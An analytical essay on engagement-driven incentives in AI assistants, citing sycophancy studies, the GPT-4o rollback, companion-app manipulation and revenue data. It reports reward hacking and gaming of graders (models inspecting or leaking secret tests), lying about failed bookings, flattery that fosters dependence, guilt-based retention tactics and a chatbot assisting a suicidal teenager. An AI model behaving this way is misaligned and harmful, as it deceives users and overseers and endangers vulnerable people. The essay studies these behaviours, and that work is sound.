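The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye over and over to users who hadn't finished. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

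This is almost the opposite of what a feed does, since an assistant that keeps saying goodbye won't hold anyone's attention for long. Approval and time spent are different signals, so training an assistant on conversation length would presumably produce different bad habits. Han and colleagues list retention among the signals to try next.

The experiment is the best evidence here that a large company has tuned an assistant on the kind of signal that shaped feeds. It is weaker evidence of harm, because nobody followed the users to find out whether they were worse off. Expert raters judged the loss of helpfulness by their own standards, and some users may like a more cheerful chatbot. Even at the highest weight, users gave only about 1,280 hearts per million replies, up from about 1,000, so nearly all users' opinions went unrecorded.

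### What one flattering conversation does

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI assistants flatter people and how the flattery affects them. Across thousands of requests for advice, 11 models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than human advisers did. The study also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided in every case that the poster was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

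In the most realistic of the team's three experiments, 800 Americans described a conflict from their own lives to an AI and discussed it over eight turns. The researchers made one version of the AI about as sycophantic as leading commercial systems and another version not sycophantic. People who talked to the sycophantic version were afterward about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. In the 2025 version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues reported that people rated the sycophantic AI's replies about 9% higher in quality.

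RLHF would learn from ratings like that, so a company that trained on them would be rewarding advice that made people less willing to apologize. The flattery worked equally well whether its tone was warm or mechanical, and whether people thought the advice came from a person or an AI.

These effects come from a single session, and the researchers measured only what people said they would do. Someone who feels fully justified right after the session may still apologize a few hours later. The forum's verdicts also came from strangers who had read only one side of each quarrel, although the models were given only that side too.

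*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, found that users also gave higher ratings to everyday conversations with Claude that had more potential to weaken their grasp of reality, their judgment or their control over their actions. The study looked for this potential in 1.5 million conversations. Its examples include Claude confirming a user's belief that they are being persecuted, passing moral verdicts on people who aren't present, and writing entire personal messages that users seem to have sent word for word. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common on topics such as relationships.

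The study was observational, so the higher ratings may partly reflect who has such conversations and who bothers to rate them. It also identified the potential for harm without establishing that users were harmed. But it suggests that training on these ratings alone would favor the conversations that worried the researchers most. Even at a rate of one in a thousand, an assistant that holds 100 million conversations a day could have up to 100,000 severe cases daily.

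### What happens over several weeks

People use assistants repeatedly, so the harm could accumulate or wear off. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a main study of 1,364 Americans. Most discussed personal matters every other day for three weeks with an AI that either agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. The rest used no AI.

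By the end, people with the agreeable AI rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one. The difference was 0.20 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. People with the agreeable AI were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. They didn't spend less time with other people, but they felt less satisfied with that time. The researchers think that an AI that understands people without effort raises the standard by which they judge their friends. In their data, the closer the AI came to making people feel as understood as their friends did, the more their satisfaction dropped.

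The team preregistered social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so the finding needs replication. Three weeks of flattery had no detectable effect on intellectual humility. This is a little surprising if flattery distorts judgment as much as the single-session experiments suggest.

A longer study from Britain tested friendliness instead of agreement. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, made five versions of one model by adding or subtracting a pattern of internal activity. Adding the pattern made the model behave more like a friend. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user. The coldest was formal and distant. For four weeks, 2,028 adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

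In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones more. They never found the warm versions more helpful. But people with warm versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in the future.

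The researchers describe this as a split between liking and wanting, in which people's desire for something grows while their enjoyment of it falls. It resembles the potato-chip model of feeds, in which the impulse to take another item outlasts the pleasure. About 23% of participants showed this pattern. Roughly one more person showed it for every 23 who had a warm version instead of a cold one.

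Warmth had no measurable effect on mental health or loneliness. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations, whichever version they used. The clearest harm from the warm versions was therefore that people became attached to something that did them no measurable good, which is much milder than the harms in the simulated experiments.

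Enjoyment and attachment both peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and the warmest version put people off. Users' tastes would therefore stop a company from making its assistant as clingy as possible, but not from making it moderately clingy. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were warmer. The typical 2025 model was already more than halfway from neutral to the level that produced the most attachment.

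### Users who notice

Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try short, unlabeled chats with an agreeable, a neutral, and a challenging AI, then choose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the agreeable one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. The other 45.4% chose the neutral or challenging one, and those who chose the challenging one tended to say that it gave the most objective advice.

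*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines how people describe flattery in about 3,600 posts and 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many complained that praise wasted their time or made them trust the answers less. One startup founder tested the chatbot by proposing bad business ideas and found that it supported all of them. Others asked Claude or Gemini the same question, or pretended to be the other person in an argument to see whether the chatbot changed sides. Some wrote standing instructions telling ChatGPT to be critical.

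Market discipline depends on this kind of behavior, since customers who compare products can leave the worse one. The study can't show how common it is, because the researchers searched for posts about flattery, and people who post in such a forum are unusually interested in chatbots. Most of the tests also required some independent knowledge of the right answer. The founder, for example, knew that the ideas were bad, but someone who asks whether they were unfair to their sister has no such check and is likely to take agreement as good advice.

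Not everyone who notices flattery wants less of it. Some users who were isolated, or coping with trauma or mental illness, said they looked for affirmation and found it helpful. Noshin and colleagues therefore argue that removing flattery entirely would be a mistake. But other users in the same forum thought lonely people were the most likely to become dependent on it, and both groups may be right.

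### Which remedies worked?

Telling users about the problem does little to solve it. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which warning labels changed people's opinion of a sycophantic system but did not reliably reduce its influence on them. Telling the model not to flatter has helped only partly.

Adding safety data to the training mix can make a model look safer than it is. When Williams and colleagues added standard safety data, up to three-quarters of the total, their model did better on safety tests but still encouraged vulnerable users. Having another AI remove harmful conversations before training worked better, though not in every task. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model began to talk users out of booking, for instance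 by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

Another approach is to correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty on agreeing with a false claim that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. In the worked example, the penalty is 0.2, which exactly cancels the raters' bias and leaves flattery at 30%. They haven't tested this minimal penalty in training, and it depends on software that can reliably recognize undeserved agreement. Meta's experiment suggests the cruder option of giving users' approval a low weight. At a weight of 0.1, the chatbot lost a quarter as much helpfulness as at 0.3 but still gained about a third as many extra hearts.

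The largest improvement came from changing whose approval counts. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had a model list the other people its advice might affect, such as the user's partner or coworkers, and judge whether each would accept a reply. They then trained the model to prefer replies that everyone could accept. Across four small models, the share of replies endorsing users' plans to do harm fell from 34.4% to 3.4%. On the Reddit quarrels where the forum had blamed the user, the models still sided with the user 34.1% of the time, down from 75.0%. The method needs no extra human raters, but the figures don't show whether people would keep using an assistant that replied this way.

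Anderson and colleagues propose that companies wait to ask users for feedback until they can say whether they regret a decision or have made progress toward a goal. They also propose that every provider offer an optional mode trained on these outcomes, in which users can choose to have the assistant challenge them. Nobody has tested such a mode at scale, and few people may turn it on, judging by Instagram's experience with optional settings.

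Waiting would probably correct for some of the appeal of warmth, since the British participants' preference for friendly versions had fallen by more than half after a month. It might not correct for the appeal of flattery, because Ibrahim and colleagues found that people given an agreeable AI felt increasingly understood by it over three weeks, and that this feeling grew faster than it did among people given the neutral one.

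## Do AI companies earn more when their assistants flatter or hold users?

Users tend to rate a flattering assistant highly, but flattery is profitable only if it attracts or keeps users who bring in more revenue than they cost to serve. The most detailed evidence on whether flattery keeps users comes from OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, which became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024.

### The version that users preferred

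In April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, OpenAI updated GPT-4o. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes such as new ways of using memory and more recent data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

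OpenAI engineers made many candidate versions of ChatGPT and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then A/B tested these on some users, and a version that staff called HH won. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees interviewed for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

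The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought it felt wrong because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. But OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could block a release, although its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI's safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help. Managers therefore had to weigh good numbers against a few colleagues' unease, and they released HH.

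OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one person mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT said the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

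Both sides of the argument about markets can use this case. Skeptics can point out that the worse model scored better on OpenAI's measures of demand, and that managers trusted those measures over their own experts. Optimists can reply that customers noticed the problem within hours and OpenAI began withdrawing the model within three days, whereas Facebook took more than two years to stop counting an angry reaction as several likes. OpenAI also promised to block launches over problems with behavior and personality, even when A/B tests look good.

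Users judged HH favorably in the test and unfavorably in public, probably because they saw different replies. In the test, each person mostly saw replies to their own messages, and people easily believe compliments about their own ideas. After the release, people could share ridiculous replies that others had received. OpenAI has not said that many customers canceled, so embarrassment may have been a bigger reason for the reversal than lost sales.

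### What the complaints didn't fix

The version that OpenAI restored was itself sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it dated from late March and was among "the last couple of" updates that Altman said had made ChatGPT too flattering. OpenAI kept it because it had improved at math, science and coding. Public complaints led OpenAI to undo the sudden, absurd increase in flattery within a few days, but the company didn't release a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August.

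The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. In one case, Adam Raine, a California teenager, discussed suicide with the chatbot for weeks before killing himself in April. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him instructions for tying a noose.

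These cases don't show how often ChatGPT causes a crisis, since some of these people might have become ill anyway. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people at the time, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. The estimate doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused those signs either, but it suggests how many vulnerable people an overly agreeable assistant can reach.

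By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general joined Florida in suing the company, accusing it of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't, according to Tech Policy Press. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users. As with social media, the customers who were harmed most had little power in the market, and their families turned to the courts.

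### The pressure to bring the friend back

OpenAI was already training ChatGPT on users' preferences before the April update, which was an extreme case of the practice. ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day and recorded which they preferred, and engineers trained GPT-4o on the results. According to a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Low's *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (2025), prerelease versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' replies. A person who worked on the model said the rise in daily users was "like a 'wow' bump".

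This is stronger evidence for the skeptics than the April update, because it covers months of use by the whole public. But it comes from people familiar with internal dashboards, not from a published experiment, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rise came from flattery. Some of it might have come from clearer writing, which a model could also have learned from the same comparisons.

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users protested that the new model was cold. One wrote that OpenAI had "killed off someone" they had come to appreciate as a friend. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, again over protests, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure probably understates the model's appeal, since users who didn't pay couldn't choose it.

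Psychiatrists at Stanford and the advocacy group Common Sense Media had found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. The safer product therefore met more resistance from some loyal customers. In October 2025, Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told staff that the new version wasn't connecting with users and that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Customers could soon choose a friendlier personality, and Altman said OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems.

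In December, after Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken OpenAI's models on LM Arena, Altman declared a "code red" and asked for "better use of user signals". OpenAI said it balanced users' feedback with expert review and had adjusted training to keep the feedback from having too much influence. It also reported that changes to GPT-5 had led to 65% fewer replies that fell short of its mental health guidelines. OpenAI had changed its methods, but competition still gave it a reason to rely more on users' approval, months after that approval had caused its worst failure.

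### Who pays for another hour?

More use doesn't necessarily bring in more money. *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026) reports that OpenAI had $10 billion in revenue and a $10.9 billion operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. Businesses and consumers each supplied about half of the revenue. Nearly 100 million people, about 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, paid for it. Excluding advertising revenue, these figures imply roughly $16 a month from each paying user.

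| Source of revenue | Who pays | Effect of an extra hour of use |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer subscriptions | The user, usually a fixed fee | Raises computing costs; pays only if it prevents a cancellation or leads to an upgrade |
| Developers' access to models | The developer, by amount used | Raises both revenue and costs |
| Advertising | The advertiser | Raises revenue if it leads to more or better-priced ads, but also raises costs |
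| Free use without ads | Nobody | Raises costs; pays only if the user later subscribes |

A subscription can reward longer use indirectly. Ignoring other costs, the profit from one customer is:

total profit = (monthly fee − monthly computing cost) / monthly cancellation rate

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fee is $20 and each message costs the company one cent.

| | Messages a month | Profit a month | Average months subscribed | Total profit |
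|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use, 10% cancel each month | 500 | $15 | 10 | $150 |
| Double the use, 10% cancel | 1,000 | $10 | 10 | $100 |
| Double the use, 5% cancel | 1,000 | $10 | 20 | $200 |

If a friendlier assistant doubles use but customers cancel as often as before, the company loses a third of its profit. The change raises profit only if the cancellation rate falls below about 6.7%. Social media feeds have no such threshold, because another hour of scrolling costs the platform very little and lets it show more ads.

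There is no public data on whether flattery reduces cancellations that much. OpenAI has a reason to care, since Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) lists its subscriber cancellation rate as a continuing problem. The most profitable subscribers, though, are those who pay without using the service, because usage adds computing costs. FlowingData's *falling out of love with a chatbot* (2025) describes a woman who fell in love with a ChatGPT persona and kept paying $200 a month after she had almost stopped using it. Her attachment had helped sales, but she was more profitable once she rarely used the service.

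AI companies have less reason to make their assistants flatter when they sell to businesses. A firm that pays for an assistant usually wants finished work, and the manager who approves the bill may never talk to it. Charging by use rewards long-winded answers or needless steps, but the customer can see the bill and compare suppliers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits OpenAI's recovery to better models, price cuts and AI agents that automate work. OpenAI's business revenue doubled from the previous quarter, while its consumer revenue grew 20%.

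Anthropic's results support the optimists too. The company refuses advertising, and its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, well above OpenAI's, though part of the gap exists because Anthropic counts sales made through partners in full. Its success shows that a company can prosper without selling attention, but much of its growth came from coding and other business use, so it doesn't show that people will pay for honest advice about a marriage.

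Developers who build on an AI company's models can also bring in the incentives of other industries. Replika, an app that offers artificial friends, once ran on OpenAI's model. OpenAI charged by usage, so its revenue from Replika depended on how long users talked to their companions. Some OpenAI employees thought this was too risky, while others thought adults should decide for themselves. The two companies eventually parted, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its models for adult content.

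### Advertising in ChatGPT

Advertising is the part of OpenAI's business most like a social media feed. Before the holidays, ad revenue reached an annual pace of $2 billion, about 4% of the company's total pace of $50 billion at the end of November. The Cyber Monday figure would be about 6%. At the $2 billion pace, ads bring in less than $2 a year for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, while Meta earned about $55 in 2025 for each person who uses its apps daily. OpenAI's ad revenue could therefore grow a great deal if its ads work nearly as well as Meta's.

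ChatGPT's ads depend on the content of the conversation. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), software turns the conversation into search terms and numerical summaries to find possible ads, and a language model that reads the chat suggests others. A separate system writes the reply, so a fault in the advertising service doesn't delay the answer.

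Separating the system that handles ads from the one that writes replies makes it harder for an advertiser to influence a reply. But the company still has the incentive Anthropic warned about, to prolong conversations, and longer conversations also reveal more about what the person might buy. The company could therefore earn more when its assistant asks another question, even if the assistant never mentions a product.

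However, the incentive may be weaker than on a feed. OpenAI promotes the ads as reaching people while they make decisions, such as which software to buy or how to plan a renovation. One ad at that moment could be worth more than dozens shown during an evening's chat about loneliness. The 50% rise around Cyber Monday fits this explanation, because people were probably shopping more, rather than chatting 50% more. If advertisers mainly pay for purchases, OpenAI gains more from helping shoppers than from keeping people company.

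### A new target for the company

In December 2026, OpenAI stopped treating the number of users as its most important measure. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) describes a memo in which Greg Brockman, the company's president, told staff to focus on "time-discounted revenue", which is expected future revenue with later income counted for less. Brockman wrote that weekly users "require a second step to turn into revenue".

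The change weakens the comparison with feeds, because it directs employees toward paying customers and away from use for its own sake. OpenAI's shortage of computing power adds to this effect, since a free user who chats for hours uses capacity that could serve a paying business. *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It's Not More Users* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes Brockman as saying that greater efficiency lets the company put more computing to "revenue-generating purposes".

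But revenue measures users' welfare no better than daily visits do. In the memo, Brockman also asks for most projects to have targets about six months away. Facebook's penalties for clickbait lowered use after a month and raised it only over two years, so a manager with a six-month target might have dropped them. Brockman made exceptions for long-term investments such as drug development. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026) reports that he also told staff to resist pressures that interfere with the company's mission. OpenAI still plans to increase its weekly users.

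Some customers do punish a bad assistant. Yildirim attributes much of OpenAI's recent sales trouble to the reception of GPT-6.2, which some early users called unusable. The model's reception can't explain all of the trouble, because revenue had been flat for two months by the end of November and the model came out only that month. Those users were also complaining about a kind of failure that buyers notice, and buyers may reward a model that is too agreeable.

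### What can outsiders check?

OpenAI addressed the comparison with feeds in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published in August 2025. It said it didn't measure success by time spent or clicks and cared more about whether people left having done what they came for. It also said it tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product was useful.

OpenAI could keep that promise and still select for flattery, because return visits are also a form of engagement. HH won its A/B test partly because people came back to it more often. A person might return daily because an assistant solves problems well or because it has become the only one who seems to understand them, and a count of visits can't distinguish the two. Longer use isn't always a sign of harm, either. An assistant that takes an hour to help someone learn algebra may have done more good than one that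 gives the answer in ten seconds.

Outsiders can test how often a public model sides with users who are in the wrong, and they can see whether ads have appeared in Claude, so Anthropic couldn't quietly abandon its refusal to carry them. But they can't normally see which signals a company trains on, how heavily it weights them or which metrics it uses to decide on a launch. The public learned of the 5% goal because employees talked to reporters. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former staff, and such interviews are a slow and unreliable way to audit an industry.

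The experiments that companies already run would provide stronger evidence. If OpenAI published how each candidate model affected sycophancy, return visits and cancellations, outsiders could see whether the three rise together. An independent auditor could check this without revealing commercial secrets. A settlement that the states obtained by suing Meta now requires something similar for teenagers' accounts.

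### Companion apps

Companion apps, whose characters act as friends or partners, resemble feeds more closely than general assistants do. People use them mainly for the conversation itself, so they often have no task to finish that would end the visit. The companies have good reason to treat a longer conversation as a better product.

Chai, one such company, openly trained its chatbots to prolong conversations. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues trained a reward model on signs of users' interest, such as whether they kept talking. For each turn, the chatbot wrote several replies and sent one that the reward model scored highly. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, the method lengthened conversations by up to 70% and increased retention by more than 30%.

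Chai used a small model that is now well out of date, and the paper didn't measure whether users were better or worse off. Some of the gain may have come from removing dull or confused replies. Still, the result clearly shows that training on conversation length can work commercially. Meta's chatbot, trained on heart reactions, had learned to say goodbye too soon, which would have hurt Chai's business.

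Some companion apps try to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells across six popular apps. Roughly four in ten drew a manipulative reply, such as an appeal to guilt or a hint that the character had something more to reveal. In experiments with American adults, replies like these increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The baseline was very small, since people who received an ordinary farewell had little reason to continue.

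Participants kept talking out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment, much as in the potato-chip model of feeds. But the same tactics made them more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it, especially when the character sounded needy or controlling. A company that measured only the length of conversations would keep the guilt appeals, but it might remove them if it also tracked later cancellations. One of the six apps, Flourish, used no such tactics.

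Replika's history shows that a company can make money from its users' attachment. Many users fell in love with their AI companions, and the company began charging for erotic messages. Distraught users wrote in online forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts. They had a strong reason to pay and couldn't easily switch to a competitor, because another app would have offered a different character.

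Yet holding people's attention doesn't guarantee a profit. Character.AI, a companion service once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, which suggests but doesn't prove that the harm destroyed the company.

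The lawsuits may have contributed, but other causes are plausible. Google had hired away Character.AI's founders in 2024, and in late 2025 Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended chats, which reduced its audience. It also paid for computing whenever someone talked to a character, and it lacked the business customers who support OpenAI and Anthropic. If the lawsuits prompted the age restriction, the effects of legal pressure and lost usage are hard to separate. In early December, a buyer bid just over $32 million for the platform, subject to a court's approval, and Character.AI said the service would keep running.

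## Where does the comparison between feeds and assistants fail?

Companion apps closely resemble feeds, but most people use general assistants, which differ from feeds in several ways. Some of these differences make it easier for customers to punish bad behavior, while others could let an assistant do more harm than a feed.

### Results that users can check

People can test much of what an assistant gives them. A program runs or crashes, and the tax office may write to them about a wrong figure on a tax return. They have no similar way to test whether an hour of scrolling through a feed was bad for them.

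How soon a customer notices a flaw depends on how often they check:

average uses before noticing = 1 / (share of uses checked × share of checked uses with the flaw)

If an assistant gets 4% of its tasks badly wrong, a firm that tests every piece of code will find a failure after 25 tasks on average. Someone who asks for advice about their family, and learns whether it was good only one time in fifty, will need an average of 1,250 conversations to discover a failure, which takes about eight years at three conversations a week.

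This difference greatly weakens the precedent for software and similar work, but hardly weakens it for personal advice. Even in software, a firm's tests catch only the flaws they check for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites an evaluation by METR, an organization that tests AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its submissions that would reveal information about a task's secret tests. Customers may also keep using a model they know sometimes cheats if it is the most capable one they can buy.

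### Rules, judges and tests in training

Feeds learn mostly from users' reactions, although platforms add quality scores and surveys. AI companies train assistants on users' approval too, but they add a wider range of other signals, including written rules, ratings from other AI models, and automatic tests, such as whether a program gives the right output. These signals can reduce flattery. This weakens the premise that companies tune assistants the way platforms tune feeds, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

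Automatic tests can also teach a model to satisfy whatever scores it instead of the person who asked. Højmark and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved partway through training, without any safety training. In one hand-picked example, a user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the request showed that the grader (the software that scores replies) rewarded even ones. The model ignored the user's request. On tests for this tendency, the saved versions searched for or opened the grading program in up to a third of attempts. A company that relies less on users' approval and more on tests may get a model that flatters users less but more often puts its score ahead of their requests.

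### Conversations without an audience

Anger spreads well on a feed because other people are watching. The blog post *Outrage for groups, adoration for individuals* argues that outrage drives people away in one-to-one conversations, so chatbots hold attention with praise instead. ChatGPT's worst update fits this description. The post goes too far when it says the intention is the same as on social media, since some of ChatGPT's flattery was a side effect of training on approval.

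One of the most worrying ways that feeds may affect society is by rewarding politicians for attacking their opponents. Polish and Spanish parties told Facebook that its ranking did this. Conversations with an assistant are private, so a politician can't win followers by attacking opponents in someone else's chat with Claude. The history of feeds therefore gives little reason to expect that assistants will coarsen politics in this way.

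Assistants can still harm bystanders. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery made people less willing to apologize, and the person owed the apology wasn't part of the conversation. Because conversations are private, people who might object to a bad reply don't see it unless the user shares it.

### Leaving without losing friends

Someone can switch from ChatGPT to Gemini without persuading their classmates to switch too. Assistants therefore have no close equivalent to the collective trap that kept students on TikTok, which is a strong argument for the optimists' view.

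There is little evidence on how readily people switch between assistants. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an experiment in which 1,884 Americans compared answers from four AI systems and later chose one for a task that paid them for accuracy. Overall, 71% returned to a model they had preferred before, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. The paper's formula implies a rate of about 77% among people who saw brand names and about 65% among those who saw neutral labels. Brand loyalty may explain part of this, but most people returned even when they couldn't see the brand. They may have returned because they liked the answers, not because they found it hard to switch.

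Nobody in the experiment had anything to lose by switching. Someone who has spent two years telling an assistant about their job, health and family would have to start again with a rival, unless they could take the record with them. Stored memory could therefore keep people with an assistant somewhat as friends keep them on a feed. Leaving the assistant would still be easier, because one person can move their own records without getting a whole campus to switch.

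### Outsiders can question the model

Flattery by assistants is much easier to expose than the effects of feed ranking were. Every feed is different, so researchers had to recruit hundreds of users to study Twitter's ranking. Anyone can ask a public assistant a question and publish the reply, and a journalist or competitor could repeat the tests by Cheng and colleagues on new models.

This advantage shrinks as assistants adapt to each user. *AI Pandering* (2026) describes an audit in which language models pose as people with different politics to test whether ChatGPT and Grok give them different accounts of political reality. In a related experiment, Törnberg and colleagues trained three models on feedback that named each user's party. Mistral-7B then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about 19 to 24% of new questions, compared with 3 to 4% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. These figures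 are rough because the team trained each model only once. But if commercial assistants behave like Mistral, testers have to imitate many kinds of user to learn what the assistants are telling the public.

### Do assistants move people toward expert opinion?

Some commentators think assistants will reverse the political effects that critics blame on feeds. The writer Dan Williams, quoted in Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026), argues that social media shifted influence from experts to the masses and that language models shift it back. Burn-Murdoch's Financial Times analysis, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (March 2026), seemed to confirm this. He found that every chatbot he tested nudged users away from extreme positions, with Grok moving them toward the center-right and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek toward the center-left.

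James Rosen-Birch, writing in UnHerd (2026), objected that the users in the analysis were themselves language models. The analysis also appears to have calculated each user's new opinion as a weighted average of their old one (80%) and the chatbot's reply (20%). If so, the formula produces part of the result, because any chatbot less extreme than its user will seem to have a moderating effect. On a scale from −10 to 10, for example, a user at 10 who talks to a chatbot at 2 ends up at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. The analysis is therefore decent evidence about what chatbots write, but poor evidence about their effect on people's opinions. Rosen-Birch also complained that it ignored sycophancy, which seems unfair, because Burn-Murdoch reports that the result held after allowing for sycophancy and even when the chatbots knew the user's politics.

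Experiments on people provide better evidence. For *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) recruited 4,088 Americans and had most of them discuss policy proposals with one of six assistants for about ten minutes, while a control group discussed travel. They compared the changes in opinion with those from four deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and talks in small groups. Across 65 proposals, the policy discussions tended to shift average opinion in the same direction as the polls had, but the travel conversations did not.

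This is encouraging if deliberation is a good standard for how people should change their minds. But the assistants seem to have informed people without bringing their opinions closer together. The polls on national politics had brought Democrats and Republicans 0.31 points closer on an 11-point scale, while the conversations with assistants left the gap about the same. The overall spread of opinion on those questions rose by 0.11 points, though the control group's results were too similar to rule out chance.

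Other experiments also give a fairly favorable picture:

- *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with GPT-4 lowered the confidence that 1,968 participants had in their political views, for up to 21 days. They did not raise it, even though some versions had instructions to strengthen people's views.
- Costello, Pennycook and Rand found in 2024 that talking to an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories.
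- A 2026 article in PNAS Nexus, cited in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), found that conversational AI increased political knowledge as much as searching the internet did.

The GPT-4 result is surprising because flattery made people surer of themselves in personal quarrels. People may have heard the arguments about immigration so often that one more conversation that agrees with them adds little.

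These benefits depend on what the company, or whoever instructs the model, wants it to do. The title of *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) states the opposite of the 2024 finding. People also have to be willing to listen. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), people strongly warned that a model was politically biased found it 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive. They were also less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again (0.20). *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) acknowledges that committed partisans may never choose to talk to a chatbot that contradicts them.

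### Can partisans pull assistants apart?

Törnberg and colleagues describe how assistants could come to divide people even if today's do not. Democrats and Republicans would first choose different models. Each company would then train on feedback from its own users, pushing the models apart. If users noticed the difference, even more of them would choose the model that suited their politics.

Some evidence supports the first step. In the experiment with four AI systems, Republicans were more likely to choose Grok and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points at first and 19.9 in the later task, although that task paid people for accurate answers.

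To test the second step, the researchers trained two copies of each model on artificial feedback based on Pew surveys. One copy learned from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other from the reverse. The researchers asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties disagree strongly. The two copies of Qwen gave different answers to 41% of the questions, compared with 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral. For each model, the average difference went in the expected political direction in all five runs, which would happen by chance once in 32 tries.

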